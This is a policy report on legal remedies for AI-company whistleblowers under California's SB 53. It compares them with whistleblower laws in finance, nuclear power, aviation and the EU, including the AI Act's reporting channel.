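4. The Labor Commissioner issues a decision. If the employee wins, the employer has 30 days to comply or settle, after which the office's lawyers can sue to enforce the decision.

The office can order the employer to reinstate the employee, pay lost wages with interest, and remove negative reports from the employee's file. If the office rejects the complaint, the employee can still sue. The public can request information from the investigation under the state's records law, so AI staff have reason to be careful about what they submit. A complaint about a dismissal can usually leave out technical secrets.

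Few employees win a formal decision. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *2021 Retaliation Complaint Report* counts 6,063 complaints received that year, 2,067 accepted for investigation, and 237 decisions, of which only nine favoured the employee. That 4% success rate understates how often employees recovered money, because the office also reached 414 settlements before any decision, though these averaged only about $7,900 each. An AI engineer could claim much more in lost wages than most workers, but would wait in the same queue.

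The backlog of retaliation cases grew from 3,378 in 2021 to 4,878 by April 2023, according to CalMatters (2023). A lawyer for low-income workers said the state had told attorneys it was hearing cases from five years earlier. The office took almost two years to respond to one claim she filed, and by then her client had disappeared. Nearly a third of the retaliation unit's 60 positions were vacant in 2022, and the legislature later funded an expansion to 94.

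It is hard to tell whether the expansion worked. State law requires a yearly report on retaliation complaints, but the California Department of Industrial Relations' list of reports, revised in June 2026, included none later than 2021. Some cases move quickly. In May 2025 the department announced that the office had recovered $40,460 from a care facility that had fired a worker for reporting unsafe conditions, and said the case had "progressed swiftly". But the nightclub bartender whose case reached the California Supreme Court complained to the office in June 2014, and the court did not rule in her favour until May 2023. Liu's opinion for the court recounts that her employer had refused the remedies the office proposed.

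### Going to court

An employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, but probably only one year to claim the civil penalty. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026 could therefore sue until about October 2029. According to Advocate Magazine's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, a successful employee can recover lost pay, compensation for emotional distress, and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

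The court can also make the employer pay a successful employee's legal fees. The legislature added this rule in 2020 despite criticism that it would encourage employees to sue rather than resolve disputes, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Without the rule, legal fees could use up much of a modest award, especially against a company that can afford to prolong the case.

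Juries sometimes award far more than lost wages. In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $52 million to five former employees of the food distributor Sysco, who said the company had punished them for raising concerns about workplace and food safety. About $21 million of this was punitive damages, according to Proskauer's *Another Nuclear Verdict Against a California Employer* (2026). In May a San Diego jury awarded $105 million to a counsellor at an addiction treatment centre who had reported harassment, a hidden camera and patient safety violations (Mondaq's *Another California Thermonuclear Verdict*).

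Judges can reduce such awards, and law firms publicise them because they are unusual. Exlitem's *Capital Group Guilty* reports a 2025 verdict of $893,000 against the investment company Capital Group under section 1102.5. Even successful lawsuits are slow. The San Diego counsellor lost her job in October 2023 and sued in January 2024, but the trial did not begin until late April 2026, according to the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *San Diego Jury Awards $105 Million to Counselor*.

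SB 53 lets covered employees, the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, seek a faster remedy by asking a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. Section 1107.1, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the judge to grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated, and to consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the developer can still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct. The Institute for Law & AI notes that temporary orders are also available to other employees who report a breach of SB 53.

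An order like this could return a safety researcher to work in weeks instead of years. It would need to specify access to models and test results as well as pay, or the company could restore the researcher's salary and give them nothing to examine. A company can more easily resist a reinstatement order from the Labor Commissioner. An employer that deliberately refuses can be fined up to $100 a day, according to CalChamber's *Protection for Reporting Labor Code Violations*. The fine would take at least 200 days to reach its $20,000 maximum, though a court could then enforce the order.

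### Lost equity and the risk to a visa

Salary may be less than half of what a dismissed AI employee loses. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. The figures are self-reported, so they may not represent all staff. If they are roughly right, the typical engineer receives $245,000 to $317,000 in equity each year, and the maximum $10,000 penalty is about a week's total pay.

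Employees usually earn equity over several years and lose any unvested part when they leave. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, the companion rule against retaliation, requires reimbursement for "lost wages and work benefits", which could include equity. California's whistleblower statutes do not expressly mention equity, but Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes it likely that an employee can recover it. Valuing the equity is harder. If a private company's value triples between the dismissal and the trial, the parties will disagree about which valuation to use. The company may also argue that the employee would have left before all the equity vested.

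Damages for lost earnings fall if the employee finds another job. An engineer on $557,000 a year who spends six months out of work and then earns the same elsewhere has lost about $279,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer, though a large one for a person. The employee could lose more if the old company's shares rise faster than the new employer's.

An employee on a work visa also risks having to leave the country. Federal rules have generally given holders of the H-1B visa, a common visa for skilled workers, up to 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Ganz and Koch therefore oversimplify when they write that dismissal will cause the visa to be revoked. Still, the Labor Commissioner is unlikely to finish an investigation in 60 days, and a trial won't be over by then. California forbids employers to threaten to report an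 employee's immigration status in retaliation for exercising a labour right, but the 60 days begin whether or not the company makes a threat.

A skilled AI researcher may find a new visa sponsor quickly, unless other companies are reluctant to hire a known whistleblower. Early reinstatement would give better protection than damages paid years later to someone who has already left the United States.

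### Suing on the state's behalf

California's Private Attorneys General Act, or PAGA, lets an employee sue for Labor Code penalties that the state could have collected itself. According to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Adolph v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, the legislature passed it because of "a shortage of government resources to pursue enforcement". An employee can also sue over violations that affected colleagues, so one product manager's complaint against Google came to cover almost 97,000 people.

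In June 2024 the legislature reformed PAGA to keep a proposal to repeal it off that November's ballot, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts PAGA Reform; November Repeal Initiative To Come Off Ballot* (2024). Morgan Lewis' *California's New PAGA Bill* (2024) and Proskauer's *PAGA 2.0* (2024) describe the main changes:

- Employees now receive 35% of the penalties instead of 25%, and the state receives the rest.
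- Courts can order an employer to change its conduct.
- The higher penalty of $200 per employee per pay period applies only if a court or the Labor Commissioner has found a similar violation in the last five years, or if the employer acted maliciously, fraudulently or oppressively. The ordinary penalty is $100.
- There are caps on penalties for employers that took reasonable steps to comply.
- The employee who sues must have personally experienced each violation.

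PAGA probably covers whistleblower claims. It applies to Labor Code provisions with a civil penalty that the state's labour agency can collect, and section 1102.5 has one. The Court of Appeal also allowed the Google employees to use PAGA to challenge secrecy rules under that section. But PAGA adds little for one dismissed employee. Section 1102.5 awards its penalty of up to $10,000 to the employee, whereas PAGA gives the state 65% of a penalty. If a court applied PAGA's split, the employee would keep at most $3,500.

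An employee who reported a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of law has an even weaker claim to penalties. Section 1107.1 protects that report but sets no penalty for retaliation, so the employee would probably have to rely on PAGA's default penalty of $100 per pay period.

PAGA is more useful against a policy that silences the whole workforce. If a developer with 5,000 employees imposed an illegal secrecy rule for a year, penalties of $100 per employee for each two-week pay period could total $13 million before any cap. Everyone bound by the rule would have experienced the violation, so the 2024 restriction on who can sue would not be much of an obstacle. The court could also order the company to withdraw the rule.

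### What arbitration changes

Many American employers require staff to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The hearings are normally closed to the public, and the losing side has little opportunity to appeal. California tried to ban employers from making arbitration agreements a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrode the ban.

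An arbitrator can award the same kinds of damages as a court, and may do so sooner. But an employee who has signed an enforceable arbitration agreement normally loses the chance to take their claim to a jury. Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, advises clients that arbitration is "the only real antidote" to very large verdicts. This advice isn't neutral, but it suggests that companies have more to fear from juries than from state penalties.

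In *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy* (2021), the state's Court of Appeal held that the Labor Commissioner can investigate retaliation even if the employee agreed to arbitrate, because she acts as a prosecutor. An employee can therefore avoid arbitration by filing a complaint with the Commissioner, but may wait a long time for a decision.

Under PAGA, the employer can send the part of the case about the employee's own treatment to arbitration, but the employee can still go to court over violations that affected colleagues. California courts have consistently preserved this right when the employee's individual claim is no longer part of the case, according to *Balderas v. Fresh Start Harvesting*, published by the human resources association SHRM. This right helps an employee challenge a secrecy policy, but not a dismissal that affected nobody else.

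### Do damages and publicity deter more than fines?

The table compares possible penalties and awards with the annual revenue of two companies. One has $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer under SB 53. The other has $5 billion, which Ganz and Koch say AI companies often exceed.

| Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for retaliation: $10,000 | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
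| One year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer: $557,000 | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| Maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53's safety rules: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Sysco verdict for five employees: $52 million | 10.4% | 1.04% |
| San Diego verdict for one employee: $105 million | 21% | 2.1% |

The smaller company earns $10,000 in about ten minutes. A developer risks a $1 million penalty for failing to report a critical safety incident, but only $10,000 for dismissing the employee who exposed the failure. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. That would have been 2% of the smaller company's revenue.

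The Institute for Law & AI accepts that a $10,000 penalty will not deter a large developer, but suggests that a retaliation lawsuit might. The verdicts partly support this. Punitive damages can reflect a company's wealth, but the US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A researcher who found an equally well-paid job after three months would have lost about $139,000 in pay. Punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $1.25 million, although compensation for lost equity or emotional distress could raise the total considerably. A highly employable AI researcher may therefore win less than the large verdicts for other workers suggest.

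A lawsuit also lets the employee's lawyers demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A developer could fear this more than the damages, especially if the documents show that it misled the public about a safety test. The Attorney General might then use the same evidence in a separate case. But judges can keep trade secrets confidential, and a company can avoid a public trial by settling.

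CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a legal publisher's guide, warns developers that retaliation could damage their reputation. The best evidence for this in the AI industry is that OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024 after press reports, without being fined. Publicity worked because the agreements were in writing and hard to defend. It is less reliable when the company can give a plausible reason for a dismissal and outsiders cannot check it, as in the case of the three researchers.

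Damages and publicity probably deter companies more than fines do, but only if the employee is willing to bring a claim. CalMatters described a survey of 1,000 California workers in which 38% said they had experienced a workplace violation, but only 10% had reported one to a state agency. Employees of AI companies have more savings than most of those workers, but they may also have more to lose. A manager who expects a dismissed researcher to settle quietly has little reason to worry about a $105 million verdict.

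### Proposals for stronger remedies

Ganz and Koch recommend making fines for retaliation proportional to revenue. A fine of 1% would cost a company with $5 billion in revenue $50 million, enough to get the board's attention. The obvious objection is that Google would pay far more than a specialist AI company for the same act, because of its advertising business. Ganz and Koch would ideally give the fine to the employee, which could encourage weak claims and produce rewards unrelated to the person's loss. Paying most of it to the state would reduce that problem. (Rewards for informants are a separate policy, covered in the next section.)

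They also suggest doubling back pay, as a federal financial law already does for some whistleblowers. This is simpler but would do less to deter a rich company. The engineer who was out of work for six months would receive $557,000 instead of $279,000. Employers can object that this pays the employee twice for the same loss, though the extra money would also compensate for risks that are hard to value, such as a damaged career.

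Their most severe proposal is to make individual managers liable, including under criminal law. A manager might ignore a fine that the company pays but take the threat of prosecution seriously. Managers might then hesitate to dismiss anyone who had complained, even for serious misconduct. In 2002 Governor Gray Davis vetoed a much milder bill, which would have made retaliation easier to prove, because he feared "a chilling effect on a supervisor's willingness to legitimately discipline problem employees". Criminal liability should therefore require proof of a deliberate attempt to punish an employee for making a protected report. This would be difficult to prove when several executives shared the decision.

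Protecting equity is easier to defend. The legislature could state that damages include equity and set a rule for valuing it. It could also let equity keep vesting until the case ends, but that would give an employee with a weak case a reason to prolong it. Holding the disputed shares in trust would protect both sides.

Ganz and Koch would also give whistleblowers on visas temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported occurred. Opponents might fear that employees would report misconduct just to extend their stay, although the reasonable-cause requirement should exclude the weakest claims. The bigger obstacle for California is that only the federal government can grant this permission.

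Companies could weaken any of these remedies by moving claims into private arbitration. Ganz and Koch would bar employers from requiring arbitration before an employee goes to court. Employers would lose a way to resolve disputes quickly and privately. A state ban would also face the same conflict with federal law as California's last attempt, so Congress would probably have to act.

### A remedy for the employee, not the model

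Even a perfect retaliation law would not stop a dangerous release. A judge can order a developer to reinstate a dismissed safety tester, pay the tester's losses and withdraw an illegal secrecy rule. But a correct warning from the tester does not give the judge authority under section 1107.1 to pause a training run or delay a release. That would take someone with power over the model, such as the company's directors or a court hearing a different kind of case.

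Reinstatement can still improve safety, because the tester can examine the next model and report what they find. But the San Diego counsellor waited 31 months after her dismissal for the verdict. In that time a developer could release the model a tester had warned about, earn money from it and replace it with a more capable one. Even if the tester then won $105 million, the company could keep selling the model.

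## How well have whistleblower laws worked in other industries and in Europe?

Studies of other industries suggest that employees expose a substantial minority of corporate fraud, that rewards lead more employees to report, and that protection from dismissal can reduce injuries at work. But employees who complain of retaliation rarely win a formal decision, even under a law with rules of proof as favourable to them as California's. In nuclear power and aviation, employees can report to an expert agency that has the power to stop unsafe operations. The European Union has some comparable powers over advanced AI models, but does not appear to have published figures on how many employees report to it.

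### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied large American companies that shareholders had sued for securities fraud between 1996 and 2004. They excluded weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They then searched news archives to find out who first revealed each one.

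Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that did not emerge through a company's own governance, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only 7%. Employees often come across evidence during their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it.

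The study credits only whoever started the process of exposing a fraud. For Enron it names the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. The researchers could not rule out secret tips from employees to journalists, so employees' true share may be higher. They also could not count frauds that nobody discovered.

Supporters of whistleblower laws often quote a much larger number. Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal, write that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The numbers match a 2016 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips uncovered 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%. The report covered 2,410 cases of occupational fraud, which staff or managers commit against their own employer, for example by stealing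 cash or inflating expenses.

Employees supplied only about half of those tips, and the rest came from customers, suppliers, anonymous sources and others. Identified employees uncovered about 20% of the cases, close to the 17% that Dyck and colleagues found. Employers also usually want to know who is stealing from them, so the 40% figure is poor evidence about reports that accuse the employer. The same is true of an older claim by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats that whistleblowers report about a third of economic crimes against businesses. Neither figure measures how often employees reveal a danger to the public.

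### Do rewards bring more people forward?

The federal False Claims Act lets someone who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other industry features, though billing fraud may also be easier for employees to document. Successful whistleblowers who sued under the act received an average of $46.7 million.

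Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, gave corporate whistleblowers protection but no reward. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection led employees to expose more fraud. The share of fraud cases exposed by auditors, however, rose from 6% to 24% after Enron and the other scandals of the time. The data ended in 2004, when few employees may have known about the new law.

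Rewards may also prevent fraud. Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examined several successful lawsuits over Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Whistleblower settlements worth $1.9 billion saved the programme nearly $19 billion by deterring further fraud. In a case about fraudulent spine surgery, patients' health improved modestly after doctors changed their practice. The average lawsuit probably deters less fraud, since these all succeeded.

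The SEC has run a reward programme since 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tested whether the programme reduced accounting fraud. This was difficult because the law applied to every public company at almost the same time, which left no obvious comparison group.

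Their solution relied on state versions of the False Claims Act. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws under which an informant might earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Dodd-Frank changed less for these companies because they already faced a risk from paid informants. The researchers compared them with companies that first faced this risk in 2011.

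Berger and Lee found that the probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. The state laws had a stronger effect where they offered larger rewards. The main weakness is that the researchers used the F-score, a formula based on patterns in a company's accounts that are typical of manipulation, instead of counting actual frauds. They also did not assess drawbacks, such as the time that companies and officials spend on weak tips.

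SB 53 offers no reward, and copying the SEC's formula, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty, would add only a small one. At SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the reward would be $100,000 to $300,000. Even the higher amount is only about six months' median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine to share. California could instead pay a fixed reward for a warning that experts later confirm, but it would have to make sure that employees did not delay warnings to collect stronger evidence and improve their chance of a reward.

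### Does protection make workplaces safer?

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

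One version of *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law achieves that, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to a highly paid AI engineer. Protecting the engineer's unvested equity would probably come closer to the effect that benefits have on other workers.

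More complaints do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on whether legal protection for workers reduces accidents. State courts began to allow the public policy claim against wrongful dismissal at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in injury rates in states that had just adopted the claim with changes elsewhere. California's courts first recognised it in 1959 and were still the only ones to do so in 1970, but 42 states had adopted it by 1990.

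Johnson and colleagues found that injury and illness rates fell by 11% to 13%. The improvement began the year after adoption and lasted several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules. The spread of the claim accounted for about 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

Statutes against retaliation had a weaker and less consistent effect, improving safety only when the penalties were large enough. Employers had more to fear from the public policy claim because juries could award punitive damages. California's maximum penalty of $10,000 for retaliation may therefore be too low to improve safety, although the punitive damages available in a California lawsuit are closer to what worked in the study.

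The safety gains were much larger at unionised employers, where a union could explain the law to workers and help them file claims. Few AI researchers have a union. Ordinary injuries are also frequent, and many employers pay higher insurance premiums after each claim, so they have an immediate reason to prevent injuries. An AI developer might ignore a small risk of catastrophe for years without any such cost.

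### How often do claimants win?

Sarbanes-Oxley is a useful test for California because its two-step rules of proof, which favour employees, are almost the same as California's. One whistleblower advocate called the law "the promised land" when Congress passed it.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly regulates workplace safety, but it also investigates retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and other laws. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* covers every decision from Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years, more than 700. OSHA decided 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Employees who appealed to the Labor Department's judges won six of 93 cases. These figures exclude complaints that the parties settled or the employee withdrew.

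OSHA rejected about two-thirds of the cases because they did not meet the law's requirements, without deciding why the employer had dismissed the employee. Some employees had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for private subsidiaries or contractors of public companies, or had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders. When OSHA did consider the employer's motive, employees won only 10.7% of the time. Moberly argues that OSHA was applying the burden of proof wrongly, because judges who considered motive found for the employee in more than half of a small number of cases.

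A finding by the Labor Department's inspector general supports his criticism of OSHA. About 80% of the agency's whistleblower investigations in the year to October 2009 had missed at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 Sarbanes-Oxley decisions for employees and 1,211 dismissals between 2002 and May 2011. Given the flaws in OSHA's investigations, this low success rate does not prove that nearly all the claims were bad.

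Congress corrected some of the problems in 2010 by doubling the deadline to 180 days and making clear that the law covers subsidiaries of public companies. Employees still rarely win. The table shows OSHA's totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023 under Sarbanes-Oxley and the two main laws for nuclear and aviation workers.

| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Nuclear | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
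| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Settled | 156 | 43 | 81 |
| Dismissed | 466 | 91 | 330 |
| Withdrawn or moved to court | 172 | 23 | 60 |
| Total | 803 | 159 | 484 |

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees won 1.9% of the cases that OSHA decided, but about a fifth of all complaints ended in settlement. Employers have most reason to settle strong claims, which leaves weaker ones for OSHA to decide. The figures omit how much employees received, so some settlements may have been small.

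OSHA may also have less time for each case in future. In fiscal year 2025 it took on 3,352 cases, and its pending investigations had been open for an average of 151 days. According to OSHA's budget request for 2027, its whistleblower programme had 145 staff positions in 2023 and 114 in 2026. The agency proposed to keep 76 and to transfer responsibility for 24 of its 25 whistleblower laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights.

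A generous burden of proof helps employees only if their case gets far enough for it to apply. Under SB 53, a developer can first dispute several points, such as whether the person was a covered employee and whether the danger was catastrophic. But California employees can go straight to court, whereas a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant must first complain to OSHA and can move to court only after 180 days without a final decision.

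### Nuclear power: the Millstone reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and can order a reactor to shut down. It keeps inspectors permanently at operating plants, so workers can speak to one in person. Federal law has specifically protected nuclear whistleblowers since 1978. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, and the NRC can separately penalise the company.

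In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, discovered that workers refuelling a reactor at the company's Millstone plant in Connecticut were moving all of its hot fuel into a cooling pool at once. The plant's safety analysis assumed that they would move only about a third during normal refuelling. They had sometimes started just 65 hours after shutdown, although the rules required 250. Galatis pressed the company to act, and in August 1995 he and an activist group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

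*Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of operation, partly because of other safety problems. The NRC required its approval before any of them could restart. It also ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent monitor to oversee the plan. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did. The NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, far less than the company lost while the plant was closed.

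This was a much stronger response than a retaliation lawsuit could have produced. The company could not sell electricity from the plant until it satisfied the regulator about both the reactors and its treatment of staff. Galatis could also point to clear rules, and NRC engineers could check whether the company had followed them.

The NRC was still slow to act. Some of its staff had known about the fuel practice for years without objecting, and press coverage added to the pressure on it. Galatis said he was harassed at work. Other nuclear workers have had little success with formal retaliation complaints, as the OSHA figures show. New complaints under the nuclear law fell from 31 in 2018 to 13 in 2023, which may be because companies treat staff better or because fewer staff think complaining is worthwhile.

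### Aviation: Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, inspects factories and can ground aircraft. A law passed in 2000 protects airline employees and contractors who report safety violations, and in 2020 Congress explicitly extended it to workers at aircraft manufacturers.

John Barnett was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory where Boeing builds the 787. He complained that workers had left sharp metal slivers near the wiring for the flight controls, and that the factory had lost track of defective parts that might have ended up in aircraft. In 2017 an FAA review confirmed that Boeing could not account for at least 53 defective parts. The agency required the company to fix the problem.

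Barnett's own complaint of retaliation went much more slowly. He filed it in January 2017 and left Boeing that March. OSHA rejected the complaint and he appealed. He died by suicide in March 2024, during the week lawyers were questioning him for a hearing due that June. Boeing denied retaliating against him, and no judge had decided the question by the time he died, more than seven years after he filed the complaint.

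The FAA could investigate the missing parts without waiting for a decision on how Barnett was treated. California's Attorney General can also investigate an employee's warning while a retaliation claim is pending, but he has no inspectors who routinely visit AI developers.

An expert regulator can fail badly too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and grounded the aircraft only in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built it, had warned Boeing's management before the first crash that exhausted workers were making mistakes. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to the design of the flight control software rather than factory errors, so acting on Pierson's warning might not have prevented them. But the case shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer to check itself, as SB 53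 largely does with AI developers.

Aviation also has a way to report problems without accusing anyone. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other staff, who do not need to show that anyone broke a rule. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. The system has collected a great many reports of errors and near misses.

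### What transfers to frontier AI?

AI employees have at least as large an information advantage over outsiders as employees in these industries do. A nuclear inspector can compare a reactor with dozens of similar ones, but few people outside a frontier developer have worked with its unreleased models. This makes insiders' reports more valuable but also harder for officials to check.

Galatis and Barnett could both cite detailed technical requirements. An AI safety researcher in California has far fewer rules to cite, which strengthens the case for protecting reports of danger. The proposed federal AI whistleblower act would protect such reports nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Sarbanes-Oxley already covers publicly traded AI companies, but it mainly protects reports of fraud and securities violations.

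Protecting more reports is less useful if nobody can act on them. Ganz and Koch think that having an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections themselves, and they want any office that receives reports to have technical AI experts. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes or doubt that officials will investigate. The Attorney General could raise awareness through publicity, but would need expert staff to overcome employees' doubts about investigations.

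A state could copy parts of the older systems without licensing every AI model:

- The Institute for Law & AI points to federal rail and trucking laws, under which an agency must set up a process for reporting security problems. Its proposed government office for AI reports would follow that model.
- The embedded evaluators in California's AB 1 would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. Employees would have someone to talk to who already knew the company's models.
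- A confidential system like NASA's could collect reports of failed safeguards and near misses, including ones too minor to count as critical safety incidents.

The NASA model would be the hardest to adapt to AI. It protects the identities of people who file reports partly because thousands of pilots fly similar routes and make similar mistakes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual failure might identify the team involved. Some reports might therefore have to stay secret, which would make it harder for other developers to learn from them.

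The NRC's most effective tool at Millstone was its power to keep the reactors closed, and no California agency has a comparable power over AI models. A new agency with that power would need to decide when a model was safe enough to restart, and there is much less agreement about that than about how long nuclear fuel must cool. An AI regulator might therefore make more mistakes than the NRC, either allowing unsafe models to restart or keeping safe ones shut down, until it had similar experience.

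### Europe's Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, transport, nuclear safety and data protection. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules even if it is not strictly unlawful. People are protected only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true.

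The directive covers more people than any of the three American states' laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An outside evaluator who tests models under contract would therefore usually be protected. The directive also protects people who help someone make a report, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation.

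Companies with at least 50 workers must generally provide an internal reporting channel, but a person may go straight to the authorities. The recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch argue that without such deadlines, potential whistleblowers tend to assume that nobody will act, and they call this assumption the main deterrent to reporting. SB 53 requires monthly updates from a company's internal channel but sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond.

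If an employer harms someone who has made a report, the directive presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had good reasons. California has a similar presumption, but only for 90 days. The directive also prevents employers from using contracts to waive these rights. Someone who reveals a trade secret in a report does not break trade secret law if the report meets the directive's conditions and they reasonably believed they had to disclose the secret to reveal the breach.

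The largest difference from California is that the directive sometimes protects people who go public. They must meet one of these conditions:

1. They reported to the authorities, either directly or after trying the internal channel, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
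3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to them would lead to retaliation. An example is a case in which someone might destroy the evidence.

An employee who discovered that a developer was about to release a very dangerous model in breach of EU law might meet the second condition, but someone with a general objection to AI development would not. The directive also might not have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, even if they had worked in Europe, because a private conversation with an outside safety researcher is not an internal report, a report to the authorities or a public disclosure.

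Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States, which they say would be unprecedented there. Most laws for private employees don't protect it, but the law for federal employees does. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who was fired for telling a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. A state could adopt a version of the European rule, though the risk of exposing dangerous technical details would be greater with AI than in many other fields.

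Many European governments missed the December 2021 deadline for putting the directive into practice. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay for the delay, including €34 million from Germany. Workers' rights still vary between countries, because each state sets its own penalties for retaliation and decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports.

### The AI Act and the AI Office's channel

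Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

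The AI Act's duty to reduce risk can widen what whistleblowers are able to report. The San Francisco tester whose company lawfully released a dangerous model had no breach to report. A tester in the same company's Paris office could argue that the release breached the act because the company had not done enough to reduce the risk. That argument would be weaker for a model the company used only internally, because the act mainly regulates models on the European market.

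Reports about these models can go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, and restricting or withdrawing a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, 3% would be $150 million, which is 150 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. These powers are much closer to the NRC's than to California's, although the AI Office has little experience using them.

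The AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025, which Ganz and Koch call the first in the world specifically for AI. (Koch advised the office on it.) People can anonymously submit encrypted reports in any official EU language, receive updates and answer questions. But for more than eight months after the channel opened, the directive protected people who made reports about the AI Act only if the report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety. The directive's deadlines for replies apply to companies and national authorities but do not directly bind the AI Office.

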